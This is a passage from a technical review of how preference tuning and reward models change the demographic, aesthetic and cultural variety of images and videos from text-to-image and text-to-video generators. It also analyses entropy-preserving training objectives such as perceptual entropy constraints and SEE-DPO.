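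The first pair consists of ModelScope and InstructVideo, a version of ModelScope tuned on HPS v2.0. The second consists of VideoCrafter-2 and T2V-Turbo-V1, which was tuned on HPS v2.1 and two video models that score how well a clip fits its text. Each generator made ten videos for each of 42 activities, using prompts that specified neither gender nor ethnicity. Cai and colleagues measured ethnic variety in these 420 videos and gender in another 2,940 whose prompts named an ethnicity but no gender.

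Simpson's diversity index fell in both pairs, from 0.0538 to 0.0267 in the first and from 0.1252 to 0.1119 in the second. Neither fall is statistically significant (p = 0.17 and p = 0.49). Converting the published deviation scores back into numbers of videos shows why. The counts below are approximate, because the paper's significance tables imply figures that differ by a few videos.

| Generator | White | Middle Eastern | East Asian | Black | Latino | Entropy (bits) |
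|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope (base) | 407 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| InstructVideo (tuned) | 413 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.15 |
| VideoCrafter-2 (base) | 374 | 19 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| VideoCrafter-2, distilled without a reward | 374 | 34 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.62 |
| T2V-Turbo-V1 (tuned) | 373 | 43 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |

No generator showed an Indian or Southeast Asian person unless the prompt asked for one. In the first pair, the index halved because the number of non-White people fell from 13 to 7. Most of this change came from East Asian people, who fell from 8 videos to 1, the only significant ethnic shift in the pair (p = 0.033). ModelScope had so little variety before tuning that even a strong narrowing effect would be hard to detect.

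In the second pair, the number of White people barely changed. Their overrepresentation score fell from 0.6905 to 0.6381 only because the reference share shifted. The significance test has the same flaw. It shows a highly significant drop in the White score, from 0.686 to 0.555 (p = 0.0001), but the first score is a share of 88.6% minus one fifth and the second is a share of 88.8% minus one third.

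The mix of everyone else did change. East Asian people nearly disappeared, Black people disappeared completely, and the number of Middle Eastern people more than doubled. Most of this shift was already present in the distilled model, a version of VideoCrafter-2 trained to imitate a slower generator in fewer steps, without any reward model. Its East Asian count had fallen from 21 to 7, and its Middle Eastern count had risen from 19 to 34. Anyone comparing only VideoCrafter-2 and T2V-Turbo would wrongly attribute those changes to human preferences.

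### More men in both pairs

The evidence on gender is stronger. The average gender proportion score rose from 0.48 to 0.53 in the first pair (p = 0.11) and from 0.76 to 0.83 in the second (p = 0.009). Men's share of the people shown therefore grew from about 74% to 76% in the first pair and from about 88% to 92% in the second.

The share of women changed more for Black people than it did on average. When the prompt asked for a Black person, the share of women fell from 30% to 24% after InstructVideo's tuning (p = 0.003) and from 19% to 10% after T2V-Turbo's (p = 0.0001). InstructVideo also showed fewer Indian women (p = 0.03), while its results for the other five ethnic groups did not change significantly. In T2V-Turbo, the share of women also fell significantly among White and Latino people.

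Distillation again explains part of the difference in the second pair. The distilled model without a reward has a gender score of 0.80, so about three fifths of the rise from 0.76 to 0.83 appears before any reward is added. Cai and colleagues did not separately test the remaining rise of less than 0.03.

Clearer video may also contribute. Cai and colleagues checked how often the classifiers gave a person the same label throughout a video. The ethnic label changed at least once in 43% of the distilled model's videos, but in only 17% after tuning on HPS v2.1. They conclude that tuning makes biased portrayals more persistent. A less worrying possibility is that some of the few people labeled non-White in the base model's videos were White people whom the classifiers misread in unstable footage. Tuning would then reduce measured diversity by making the videos easier to classify. Having people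 label the few dozen videos classified as non-White from each generator could settle this and would take little work.

### One generator tuned on different reward models

A second experiment by Cai and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They started from the distilled model each time and trained it for 200 steps with the same method and the same source of video, changing only the reward model, so differences between the tuned versions come from the rewards.

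They used HPS v2.0, HPS v2.1, PickScore and two reward models they had built, one to favor pictures of men and the other to favor pictures of women. In the table, a positive reward gap means that the reward model scores pictures of men higher than pictures of women.

| Reward model used for tuning | Reward gap | Gender score of videos (0.80 before) | Share of men (90% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
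| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

Tuning on HPS v2.0 narrowed the range of people depicted, reducing gender entropy from 0.46 to 0.26 bits. Tuning on HPS v2.1 and PickScore raised it to 0.96 and 0.90 bits, which made a heavily male generator much more balanced. These two increases are the clearest evidence against homogenization in the literature. Both reward models were trained on ordinary human choices, and neither was designed to balance gender. All three changes are highly significant (p = 0.0003 for HPS v2.0 and below 0.001 for the other two).

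This fits the theory for a reward that favors the rarer group. Further tuning could produce mostly images of women, so a balanced result after 200 steps may not last. Only measurements at several stages of training would show whether the share of women levels off.

The two purpose-built models provide the best causal evidence that a generator's output follows its reward. They differed only in which gender their training labels favored, and the gender balance of the videos shifted in opposite directions. Because each model's labels favored the same gender in every matched pair, the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is in normal use.

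Cai and colleagues go further, concluding that generators largely inherit both the direction and the size of their bias from the reward model. For gender, their results support the claim about direction but not the one about size. HPS v2.0 has a gap of 0.60 in favor of men, and tuning on it multiplied the odds of seeing a man by 2.4. HPS v2.1 has a gap of only 0.10 in favor of women, yet tuning on it divided those odds by 5.8. This shifted the videos further toward women than tuning on the reward model built to favor women did.

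Attractiveness may explain the surprisingly large effect. Of the reward models, HPS v2.1 and PickScore responded most strongly when Mannering and colleagues edited faces to look more attractive, and optimizing for HPS v2.1 made faces more feminine. The reward gaps in the table come from polished FLUX pictures in which men and women may be about equally attractive. A video generator with rougher faces has more room to raise its score by changing them, and making them more feminine could be an easy way to do that. PickScore also made the face model's portraits more feminine, so the two studies agree on the direction of its effect.

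The results by ethnicity are harder to explain as simple inheritance of the reward model's bias. PickScore had favored women most strongly among Latino people and favored men most strongly among Indian people, so tuning should have added the most women to videos of Latino people. Instead, their gender score fell only from 0.87 to 0.72, while the score for Indian people fell from 0.86 to 0.25. Across all seven groups, the correlation between the reward gap and the change in the videos is about −0.7, whereas inheritance would make it positive. Seven points are too few for a firm conclusion, but an audit of a reward model evidently can't predict the outcome for each group.

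T2V-Turbo's developers also used HPS v2.1 and the same training method, but the share of men in its videos rose slightly, whereas the controlled run with HPS v2.1 alone sharply reduced the share of men. The most obvious difference is that T2V-Turbo added two video rewards, though the strength of the reward or the length of training could matter too. Knowing which reward model a developer used is therefore not enough to tell which way the generator's depictions of people shifted.

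### Ethnic variety in the controlled runs

Simpson's index did not change significantly after tuning with any of the three standard reward models. It was 0.143 in the base model, 0.126 with HPS v2.0 (p = 0.52), 0.098 with HPS v2.1 (p = 0.06) and 0.147 with PickScore (p = 0.92). Cai and colleagues describe the PickScore version as the most equitable, but its difference from the base model is far too small to support that.

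The index gives little weight to rare groups, so it can change little when they disappear. Before tuning, 374 of the 420 people were White, 34 Middle Eastern, 7 East Asian and 5 Black. With HPS v2.0, the published scores imply 364 White and 56 Middle Eastern people and nobody else. With HPS v2.1, they imply 390 White and 30 Middle Eastern people. The loss of all 12 East Asian and Black people in both runs is unlikely to be chance, although videos made from the same prompt are not fully independent. With PickScore, a few Black, Latino and East Asian people remained. Ethnic entropy was 0.62 bits before tuning, 0.57 with HPS v2.0, 0.37 with HPS v2.1 and 0.66 with PickScore.

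Tuning with HPS v2.1 therefore widened the range of genders depicted and probably narrowed the range of ethnic groups in the same run. Auditors who measured only gender or only ethnicity would have judged the tuning a success or a failure from only part of the result.

These shifts only partly match the reward models' ethnic preferences. HPS v2.0 scored Middle Eastern people highest and White people lowest in the FLUX pictures, and the videos moved in that direction. HPS v2.1 scored White people below average, but their share of the videos rose from 89% to 93%. The figure that the paper reports as a large drop in Latino representation under HPS v2.1 (−0.4352) is actually the change in the gender score for Latino people. The base model showed almost no Latino people, so their share could not have fallen much.

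### Evidence of stronger stereotypes

An average over 42 activities can't show whether tuning strengthened the link between gender and particular activities.

Cai and colleagues report that tuning on a reward model built to favor men increased the share of men most in activities such as exercising, rowing and cooking. Tuning on one built to favor women shifted activities such as baking, sleeping and sweeping toward women. More women baking and sweeping fits a stereotype, but more men cooking goes against one. Activities also differ in how far they can shift. If nearly everyone shown fishing is already a man, a reward that favors men can't add many more.

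To separate these effects, Cai and colleagues divided each activity's change by the reward model's gender gap for that activity. Sleeping, stretching and reading were the most sensitive under both models. None of the three has an especially strong association with one gender, so an activity's sensitivity to tuning does not seem to be the same as how strongly it is stereotyped.

In the significance tests for HPS v2.1, one of the standard reward models, the gender score fell by an average of 0.58, with an effect size of 1.72. This implies that the change had a standard deviation of about 0.34 across activities. With only 70 videos per activity, chance would produce some variation, but roughly half as much or less, so some activities gained many more women than others.

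This could mean that stereotypes grew while the overall balance improved. Before tuning, 90% of the people were men, so gender could carry at most 0.46 bits of information about the activity. After tuning, the limit was 0.96 bits. When a generator shows men in nearly every role, the gender split can't vary much between roles. Whether tuning with HPS v2.1 increased stereotyping depends on which activities gained women. Computing the mutual information between gender and activity from the labels for each video would show whether it did.

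The published figures allow a rough version of this test for ethnicity. If every activity had the same ethnic mix, Simpson's index within activities would average about 0.18 for the distilled base model, with ten videos per activity. The actual value is 0.14, so ethnicity already depended somewhat on the activity. After tuning on HPS v2.0, the expected value is 0.21 and the actual value is 0.13. The gap roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.08, which suggests that the additional Middle Eastern people were concentrated in a few activities. The estimate is based on 56 videos of Middle Eastern people, and it would take more videos per activity to tell whether the pattern would recur.

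## Released generators, beauty standards and cultural representation

Anyone with access to a released generator can audit it by prompting it and classifying the people in its pictures. Such audits are far more common than comparisons of a model before and after preference tuning, and they show what users receive. But each picture depends on the base model, any preference tuning, the sampling settings and often a language model that rewrites the prompt. Developers rarely release versions that differ in only one of these, so an audit can measure a skew but usually can't identify its cause.

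### Skin tone and age in beauty prompts

For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,496 prompts about appearance, such as "A man with deep wrinkles" and "A woman with narrow lips". The prompts covered men, women and non-binary people equally, with a balance of flattering, neutral and unflattering traits. The team used two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, to make 5,984 pictures. Each generator made one picture from each original prompt and another from a longer description written by a language model. Sixty women and non-binary social media users in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures.

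Raters placed 86.5% of the pictures in the three lightest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which comes from dermatology, and 45.2% in the lightest type. They judged 74% of the people to be between 18 and 34. Agreement between raters was good for skin tone (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect) and fairly good for age (0.67).

These figures describe only the two generators' output for beauty prompts. Some prompts asked for features such as blue eyes, which would favor light skin in any generator. The study also had no untuned version for comparison, and it is unclear how much preference tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has had. The paper on its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 3, describes tuning on preferred and rejected images, but another study discussed below treats 3.5 Large as an unaligned baseline.

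Users' settings can add to the skew. Many generators accept a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture. Dinkar and colleagues did not use one, but they note that F-Lite's developers suggest one that includes "deformed" and "disfigured face", and that "ugly" is a common entry elsewhere. Such a list could make faces more conventional without any change to the model's weights.

### Community-tuned versions

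Hobbyists and small companies publish many modified versions of open generators, so some comparison with the originals is possible. In *INFELM*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine generators with 246 prompts about occupations, wealth, education, crime and attractiveness, making 100 pictures per prompt. Their skew scores run from 0, when groups have equal shares, to 1, when everyone belongs to one group. For gender, a score of 0.59 means a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.87 means about 94 to 6. The score does not show which gender is more common.

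| Generator | Type | Gender skew | Skin-tone skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Base | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Base | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Openjourney v4 | Community-tuned | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| RealisticVision 5.1 | Community-tuned | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| RealisticVision 6.0 | Community-tuned | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| DALL-E 3 | Commercial | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Both RealisticVision versions were much more skewed on skin tone than the Stable Diffusion base models. Openjourney was slightly less skewed on skin tone but more skewed on gender. The classifier may account for part of the RealisticVision result. Jin and colleagues trained one of its components on pictures from RealisticVision 5.1, so the classifier's error rate may differ between that generator and the others.

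These versions are examples of style tuning, which trains a generator to imitate a chosen set of pictures rather than to raise a preference score. Jin and colleagues attribute RealisticVision's skew to its small, curated set of photorealistic images. If most of the people in those images have light skin, the generator will learn to depict people that way along with the photographic style, even if no reward favors light skin. The selection still reflects someone's taste, but the result does not show what tuning with a reward model would do.

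The largest survey of released versions provides even less evidence about people. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 generators on 100 random objects, such as an apple on a table. Its bias score combines how unevenly unrequested objects appear, how far the objects in a picture differ from those in the prompt, and how often the picture misses the requested object altogether. Higher scores mean more bias. Art and anime versions averaged about −1.15, and foundation and photorealism models averaged about −1.60.

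A generator that scores well on objects can still skew its depictions of people. RealisticVision 6.0 scored −1.51 on objects, close to the foundation-model average, but had the highest average skew of the nine generators in the study by Jin and colleagues. The categories used by Vice and colleagues also mix base and tuned models, with the SDXL base model listed under photorealism and Juggernaut XL, a community version of SDXL, under foundation models.

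### When a language model changes the prompt

Many newer generators use a language model to interpret the prompt, guided by a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such generators with four that use older text encoders in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* They wrote 1,024 prompts, from plain occupations to long descriptions, and scored how skewed the images were in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, from 0 (equal shares) to 1. The generators built on language models were more skewed at every level of detail. But they also differ from the others in training data and tuning, so this comparison can't isolate the language model's effect.

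Removing the system prompt is a better test because the weights stay the same. Doing so lowered average skew only slightly, from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA 1.5, so most of the skew in the pictures must have come from elsewhere. Park and colleagues nevertheless describe system prompts as a strong influence, and removing them did sharply reduce gendered words when the language model turned its internal representation of the prompt into text.

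Other instructions had larger effects. When the language model wrote a new fairness instruction for each prompt, average skew fell to 0.844 in Qwen-Image and 0.790 in SANA 1.5. A fixed fairness instruction instead raised skew on plain occupation prompts, from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA 1.5.

Commercial products often also rewrite the user's prompt. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) note that users typically can't turn this off and can see the revised text only through the programming interface, not on the website.

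Prompt rewriting can hide the effect of tuning. Suppose tuning reduces the share of women among pictures of doctors from 35% to 15%. If the product then adds "female" to 40% of such prompts, and the generator complies, women make up 49% of the doctors that users see. An outside auditor would find near parity, even though tuning had made the underlying model more skewed.

Prompt rewriting can also produce changes that look like effects of tuning. If an untuned generator shows 35% women and the product adds "male" to half the prompts, the share drops to 17.5% with no change in the weights. DALL-E 3 is one of the products whose prompt revisions Urman and colleagues studied, so its low gender skew in the table could come from the generator, the rewriting or both.

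### Dress, settings and regional markers

Studying cultural representation means looking at clothes, homes, food, rituals and art as well as faces. Counts of race and gender do not measure it. For example, a generator could show the same share of Indian people before and after tuning but replace their varied clothing with business suits or wedding clothes.

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects such as living rooms, work, religion and politics. They submitted each one without a location and again for 31 combinations of language and place, and examined the revised prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Revisions for the United States were most similar to those for prompts with no location. For Finland, the products added snow, pine and birch even to prompts about advertising or family life. They added pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, deserts and the word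 "Islamic" for Saudi Arabia, and sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico.

To test whether the rewriting caused stereotypes in the pictures, the researchers gave original and revised prompts to two open generators, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. Because the weights were fixed, any difference had to come from the text. Only the revised prompts made kangaroos and the outback distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones distinctive of the UK. India was a partial exception because the original prompts already produced bindis and dhotis, although the revisions added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The test covered only four English-speaking contexts and one product's revisions, but it is the clearest evidence in this area about the cause of a cultural skew, which here was prompt rewriting, not preference tuning.

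Generators have cultural defaults even when their prompts aren't rewritten. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports an audit of five open generators across six countries, with prompts about architecture, art, clothing, food, rituals and other subjects. Pictures from prompts that named no country leaned toward modern settings and most resembled those for the United States. Their similarity of 0.892 was the highest of any pair, though only slightly above that between China and Korea (0.888). The generators also made errors, such as mixing up Chinese and Japanese styles, showing incorrect Korean dress and styling Indian weddings badly. The audit didn't compare tuned generators with their untuned versions, so the American default could come entirely from the original training data.

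The same study suggests how preference tuning might erode cultural detail. When generators edited a picture five times in a row to fit a given country, CLIP scores for fit to the prompt stayed level or rose slightly, while ratings from people who knew the country fell sharply. These ratings averaged cultural representation with image quality, so some of the decline may reflect visual damage. Still, a reward model that responded as CLIP did would barely reward a generator for keeping such details.

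No study appears to have compared the cultural content of one image generator's pictures before and after preference tuning, so it is unknown whether tuning removes that content. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a related test on language models, in which fine-tuning six models on cultural data made their answers match those of human groups better but reduced the differences between cultural personas. This is not evidence about pictures, but researchers could apply the same design to image generators, measuring cultural accuracy and variety separately.

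### Requests for unpolished or negative pictures

There is better evidence on whether tuned generators can still depart from conventional beauty. In *Position* (2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues took 300 captions of everyday photographs and used a language model to add traits that reward models usually penalize, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or negative emotion. They ran each generator on both the original and altered captions.

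The table shows scores from HPSv3, a reward model that favors polished pictures. A generator that followed the altered prompt should get a low score, far below the score for its ordinary picture.

| Generator | Tuned toward | Score for altered prompt | Drop from ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting model | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Same, tuned on GenEval | Following prompts | 6.6 | 4.9 |
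| Same, tuned on PickScore | Human preference | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| FLUX Dev | Starting model | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| SDXL | Starting model | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | Aesthetics | 7.1 | 4.2 |

The Stable Diffusion 3.5 comparison is the most informative. Both tuned versions came from Flow-GRPO, but only the one trained on PickScore lost much of its ability to make unpolished pictures. The choice of reward therefore probably mattered more than reinforcement learning itself. Guo and colleagues say FLUX Dev had probably already gone through aesthetic tuning, which makes it a less reliable baseline. Playground's pictures were more polished than SDXL's, but they changed just as much when the prompt asked for flaws.

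The loss is partial. When a language model also judged which of the two pictures better fit the altered prompt, the PickScore version did not differ significantly from its base (p = 0.57), so it evidently still moved in the requested direction, but less far. DanceFlux did much worse. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the altered prompt fit that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did.

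Tuning narrowed the range of facial expressions in a test by Guo and colleagues. They inserted "happy", "sad", "angry" or "fearful" into 30 otherwise neutral prompts and used BLIP to score how well each face showed the emotion. From FLUX Dev to the tuned DanceFlux, the score for happy faces rose from 0.50 to 0.61, while anger fell from 0.51 to 0.27, fear from 0.50 to 0.33 and sadness from 0.48 to 0.36.

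Reward models show a similar preference, but to very different degrees. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored an angry version of a face above the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 70% for HPS v2 and 96% for BLIP. HPSv3 also gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.86, lower than the average for most modern generators. The paintings and the generated pictures had different subjects, so this gap is weaker evidence of a bias against artistic traditions than the tests with matched pictures.

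Guo and colleagues argue from these results that developers should not train generators toward a single standard of beauty. They say such a standard serves an imaginary average person and can lead users to adapt their taste to the model, which they call "reversed alignment". The experiments show that some tuned generators follow certain requests less well, but did not measure whether users' tastes change. The experiments also can't settle how much weight a developer should give the majority's taste.

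In the controlled video experiments by Cai and colleagues, the choice of reward model alone strongly changed the share of men. Guo and colleagues therefore overstate the division when they say that demographic bias comes mainly from the original training data, while aesthetic bias comes from human feedback.

### Can users simply ask for something else?

A common reply is that most people want polished pictures, and those who don't can ask for something else. The first claim is plausible, since reward models learned to favor polish from raters' choices. Whether asking for something else works depends on the generator and the request.

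Users can easily specify some preferences. Google's Nano Banana, which also makes conventionally attractive pictures, followed requests for unpolished images better than any other generator that Guo and colleagues tested. Flux Krea, which a company tuned to its own taste from a less processed version of FLUX, followed such requests better than FLUX Dev. A preference-tuned generator can therefore still produce a wide range of images. Dinkar and colleagues expected generators to depict unflattering traits less accurately, but raters did not find that pictures matched those prompts significantly worse overall. Some pictures still didn't match, such as those of women with full lips when the prompt specified "narrow lips".

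Image generators also usually follow requests for a particular gender. Jin and colleagues found that the depicted gender differed from the prompt in only 2.9% of pictures on average, while skin tone differed in 66.8%. The skin-tone figure probably overstates the problem, because some prompts used words such as "Asian" or "black", which do not correspond to a single band on a skin-tone scale. But asking for one attribute can also make others more uniform. Park and colleagues found that the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced White women with blond hair, although it specified neither race nor hair color.

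Stronger optimization can override even a direct request, as when pictures of "an unattractive face" became attractive under HPS v2.1. Cultural details are a different problem because people often don't think to mention them. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) give the example of a Hindu wedding, where viewers expect a sacred fire even though the prompt may not mention one. Their reward model, trained on such expectations, picked the culturally preferred picture in 83.5% of pairs, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore. A reward model can therefore learn some of these expectations, but tuning a generator strongly on a single cultural score could still produce nearly the same wedding every time.

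Specific prompts also don't improve the pictures people get when they leave details open. Some participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity in image generators, accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default but objected to one that is always Western. Participants suggested offering several pictures from different cultural settings. A product could do this by rewriting prompts, but the results would still depend on how much variety the generator retained within each setting.

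## Objectives that preserve entropy

A product can offer varied pictures for an open-ended prompt only if its generator still produces them. Several research groups have tried to keep that variety by changing the training objective or the sampling method. They say they aim to preserve entropy or diversity, but either word can refer to the finished images, the random steps that lead to them, or the people in them. A method can keep one of these kinds of variety high while another falls.

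### Adding an entropy bonus

A KL penalty holds the tuned generator near the base model. An entropy bonus rewards spread directly, wherever the base model put its probability. With both terms, the generator maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(p ‖ p_base) + α·H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(x)·log p(x)

Expanding the KL term and collecting the parts that contain log p gives

Σ p(x)·[r(x) + β·log p_base(x)] + (α + β)·H(p)

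The optimum follows by the same route as for the KL penalty alone. Define

q(x) = p_base(x)^(β/(α+β))·exp(r(x)/(α+β)) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and substituting turns the objective into (α+β)·log Z − (α+β)·KL(p ‖ q), which is highest when p equals q.

When α is zero, there is no entropy bonus and q is the usual KL-regularized optimum. Adding the bonus raises that optimum to the power β/(α+β) and renormalizes it, which divides the log-odds between any two outcomes by 1 + α/β.

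In the earlier example, the base split was 60/40 and the reward gap equaled β, and fine-tuning with only the KL penalty gave a split of about 80/20. If each group counts as a single outcome and α equals β, the new odds are √1.5 × exp(0.5), or about 2.02, and the split is about 67/33.

| α ÷ β | Share of group A | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.92 |
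| 3 | 59% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.99 |

At a ratio of about 2.5 the split returns to the base model's 60/40, and beyond that it becomes more even than before tuning.

The drawback of the bonus is that it shrinks every reward difference, including the difference between a good picture and a botched one. It also flattens the base distribution, which raises the probability of images the base model rarely produced. Some of those images show underrepresented people, and others contain errors such as six-fingered hands. Raising α to protect variety makes both kinds of image more likely.

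### Varied images of the same people

The 67/33 result assumed that the entropy bonus applied to groups of people. In practice a generator's outcomes are images, and each group contains a great many of them. If every image for a prompt shows someone from exactly one group, the entropy splits into two parts:

image entropy = group entropy + average entropy within groups

Suppose a base model shows group A in 60% of pictures and group B in the other 40%, with eight equally likely combinations of pose and background for each group. The image entropy is 0.97 bits from group plus 3 bits from pose and background, or 3.97 bits. After tuning, group B no longer appears, but group A is shown in 16 equally likely combinations of pose and background. The image entropy rises slightly, to 0 + 4 = 4 bits, even though every picture now shows the same group.

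An image-level bonus can even favor the majority. Suppose group A has N_A equally likely images, group B has N_B, and scores differ only between the groups. With α equal to β, adding up q within each group gives

odds of A after tuning = √(odds of A before) × √(N_A/N_B) × exp(gap/(2β))

If both groups have equally many images, the split is again 67/33. If the base model draws group A in four times as many ways, the middle factor is 2 and group A's share returns to 80%, which cancels the benefit of the bonus. If it draws group A in nine times as many ways, the share reaches 86%. A generator that learned from more varied pictures of men than of women could plausibly have such an imbalance. A bonus on group shares would avoid the problem, as would the methods in the next section, which target demographic attributes directly.

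### Why policy entropy stays constant

The entropy of a flow model's finished images is hard to compute because it requires the exact probability of each image. Researchers who tune language models use a substitute called policy entropy, which is the entropy of each random step, such as the choice of the next word or word fragment. Training can concentrate that choice on fewer options, so a fall in policy entropy is a useful warning, and a bonus for higher policy entropy can counteract it.

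Tan and colleagues prove that this substitute fails for flow models. Each step of the sampler in Flow-GRPO computes a mean for the next, slightly cleaner image and adds Gaussian noise:

x_next = μ(x_t) + s_t·ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and the noise schedule sets its scale, s_t, in advance. A Gaussian's entropy depends only on its width and its number of dimensions, d:

H_t = (d/2)·log(2πe·s_t²)

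The generator's weights affect only μ. Training can move the bell curve but can't change its width, so H_t stays the same. The starting noise also has a fixed entropy, so the entropy of the whole path from noise to image is fixed too.

The finished images can still collapse, because the path's entropy is the entropy of the final image plus the entropy of the route that led to it. The first can fall without changing the total if the second rises by the same amount, and many different routes then end at nearly the same picture.

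The experiments match the proof. When Tan and colleagues added an ordinary policy-entropy bonus to Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev, the Vendi score, computed on features from the image encoder DINO, was 2.74, no better than the 2.82 without the bonus. Predicted aesthetic quality also dropped. Because the entropy is constant, the bonus has no useful gradient, but estimating it from a few samples still adds noise to the updates, which may explain the drop in quality.

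### Perceptual entropy

Tan and colleagues replace policy entropy with a quantity they call perceptual entropy. They take the result of a step and the noise-free mean of the same step, decode both into pictures and pass them through an image encoder, φ. Apart from a constant, the perceptual entropy is the average of

‖φ(x_next) − φ(μ)‖² / (2·s_t²)

It is high when the noise in a step noticeably changes the picture's features. Unlike policy entropy, it depends on the weights, because the same noise can change one picture's features more than another's.

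The name somewhat overstates what the formula measures. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out a correction that a true entropy in feature space would need. It also measures spread around a single step, and for small noise it reduces to the encoder's sensitivity at the current image. A generator could in principle raise this value by producing images to which the encoder is very sensitive, without making images from different seeds less alike. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the objective preserves variety across seeds.

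The two training constraints add this quantity to the reward:

- **Perc-EC**, the Perceptual Entropy Constraint, adds λ times the perceptual entropy of the steps that produced an image.
- **Perc-VC**, the Perceptual VAE Constraint, adds λ times the perceptual spread minus the spread in the generator's own compressed image space.

By the constant-entropy proof, the spread that Perc-VC subtracts has a fixed average, so the two bonuses differ on average only by a constant. For an individual image, Perc-VC discounts spread that comes only from an unusually large draw of noise. Both bonuses go into the reward before Flow-GRPO compares the images in a group, because training was unstable when the constraint was a separate term. The extra computation adds 1% to 3% to the time per iteration.

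The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev tuned on PickScore. The diversity tests used 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The versions of Perc-EC and Perc-VC shown use PickScore's own encoder.

| Generator | PickScore | Vendi score, DINO | Vendi score, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.226 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
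| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 3.61 | 2.17 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.10 | 0.240 | 5.44 | 7.33 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 4.10 | 2.71 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 6.41 | 6.73 |

These are strong results for general image variety. With λ at 0.10, Perc-VC kept about four fifths of Flow-GRPO's gain in PickScore, and its images were slightly more varied than the base model's in DINO features. At the same setting, Perc-EC beat the KL penalty on both reward and variety but kept only about half of the reward gain.

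The CLIP column is less trustworthy because PickScore's encoder is a version of CLIP, so these runs trained the generator to spread out in nearly the same feature space that the test measured. Perc-VC's CLIP score almost tripled, while its DINO score rose by only 6%. When Tan and colleagues used DINO as the training encoder instead, the DINO score rose further, to 6.88, and the CLIP score rose less, to 3.94. Training therefore seems to mainly increase the differences that the chosen encoder detects.

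People noticed the added variety. Twenty graduate students and researchers compared sets of images from Perc-EC and Flow-GRPO without knowing which was which. Perc-EC won 82% of the judgments on diversity and 64% on overall preference. The two were close on quality, with 38% for Perc-EC and 43% for Flow-GRPO. The 100 judgments cover only 20 pairs of image sets, too few to show much about any particular kind of prompt.

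Tan and colleagues describe consistent gains in the trade-off between quality and diversity on two base models, but all their evidence on diversity comes from FLUX. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they report only GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, colors, counts and positions. Perc-EC scored 0.97 and Flow-GRPO 0.95, so the constraint did not harm prompt-following, but these scores do not show whether it made the model's images more varied.

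The Vendi scores also show why general diversity measures can't establish whether depictions of people have become more uniform. A Vendi score is an effective number of distinct images, so an even split between men and women can at most double it. Flow-GRPO reduced the DINO score by a factor of 1.8, which could result from losing nearly all gender variety or from less varied backgrounds with the mix of people unchanged.

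### The self-entropy term in SEE-DPO

Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, add an entropy bonus to training on preference pairs. They argue that base models already lack variety, so a KL penalty alone keeps the tuned model close to a narrow starting point. Their weight γ multiplies the entropy inside the KL term, so α equals β·γ in the notation above. They chose γ = 3 or γ = 5, which correspond to the last two rows of the first table in this section.

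For Diffusion-DPO, the change to the loss is simple. The original d(x) is the tuned model's error in predicting the noise minus the base model's. SEE-DPO gives the tuned model's error more weight:

d(x) = (1 + γ)·tuned model's error − base model's error

The derivation has the same weakness as a policy-entropy bonus. It applies the entropy term to individual denoising steps, but in the model that Shekhar and colleagues define, the noise schedule fixes the width of each step. The ideal solution would have wider steps than the base model, and the tuned model can't widen its steps. Any benefit must therefore come from how the new loss weights the training pairs. At the start of training, when the tuned and base models are identical, the original loss weights all pairs equally, while the new loss gives less weight to pairs for which the base model already predicts the preferred image better than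 the rejected one, and more to the others. This weighting may well slow overfitting, but it would do so by a different mechanism from preserving entropy.

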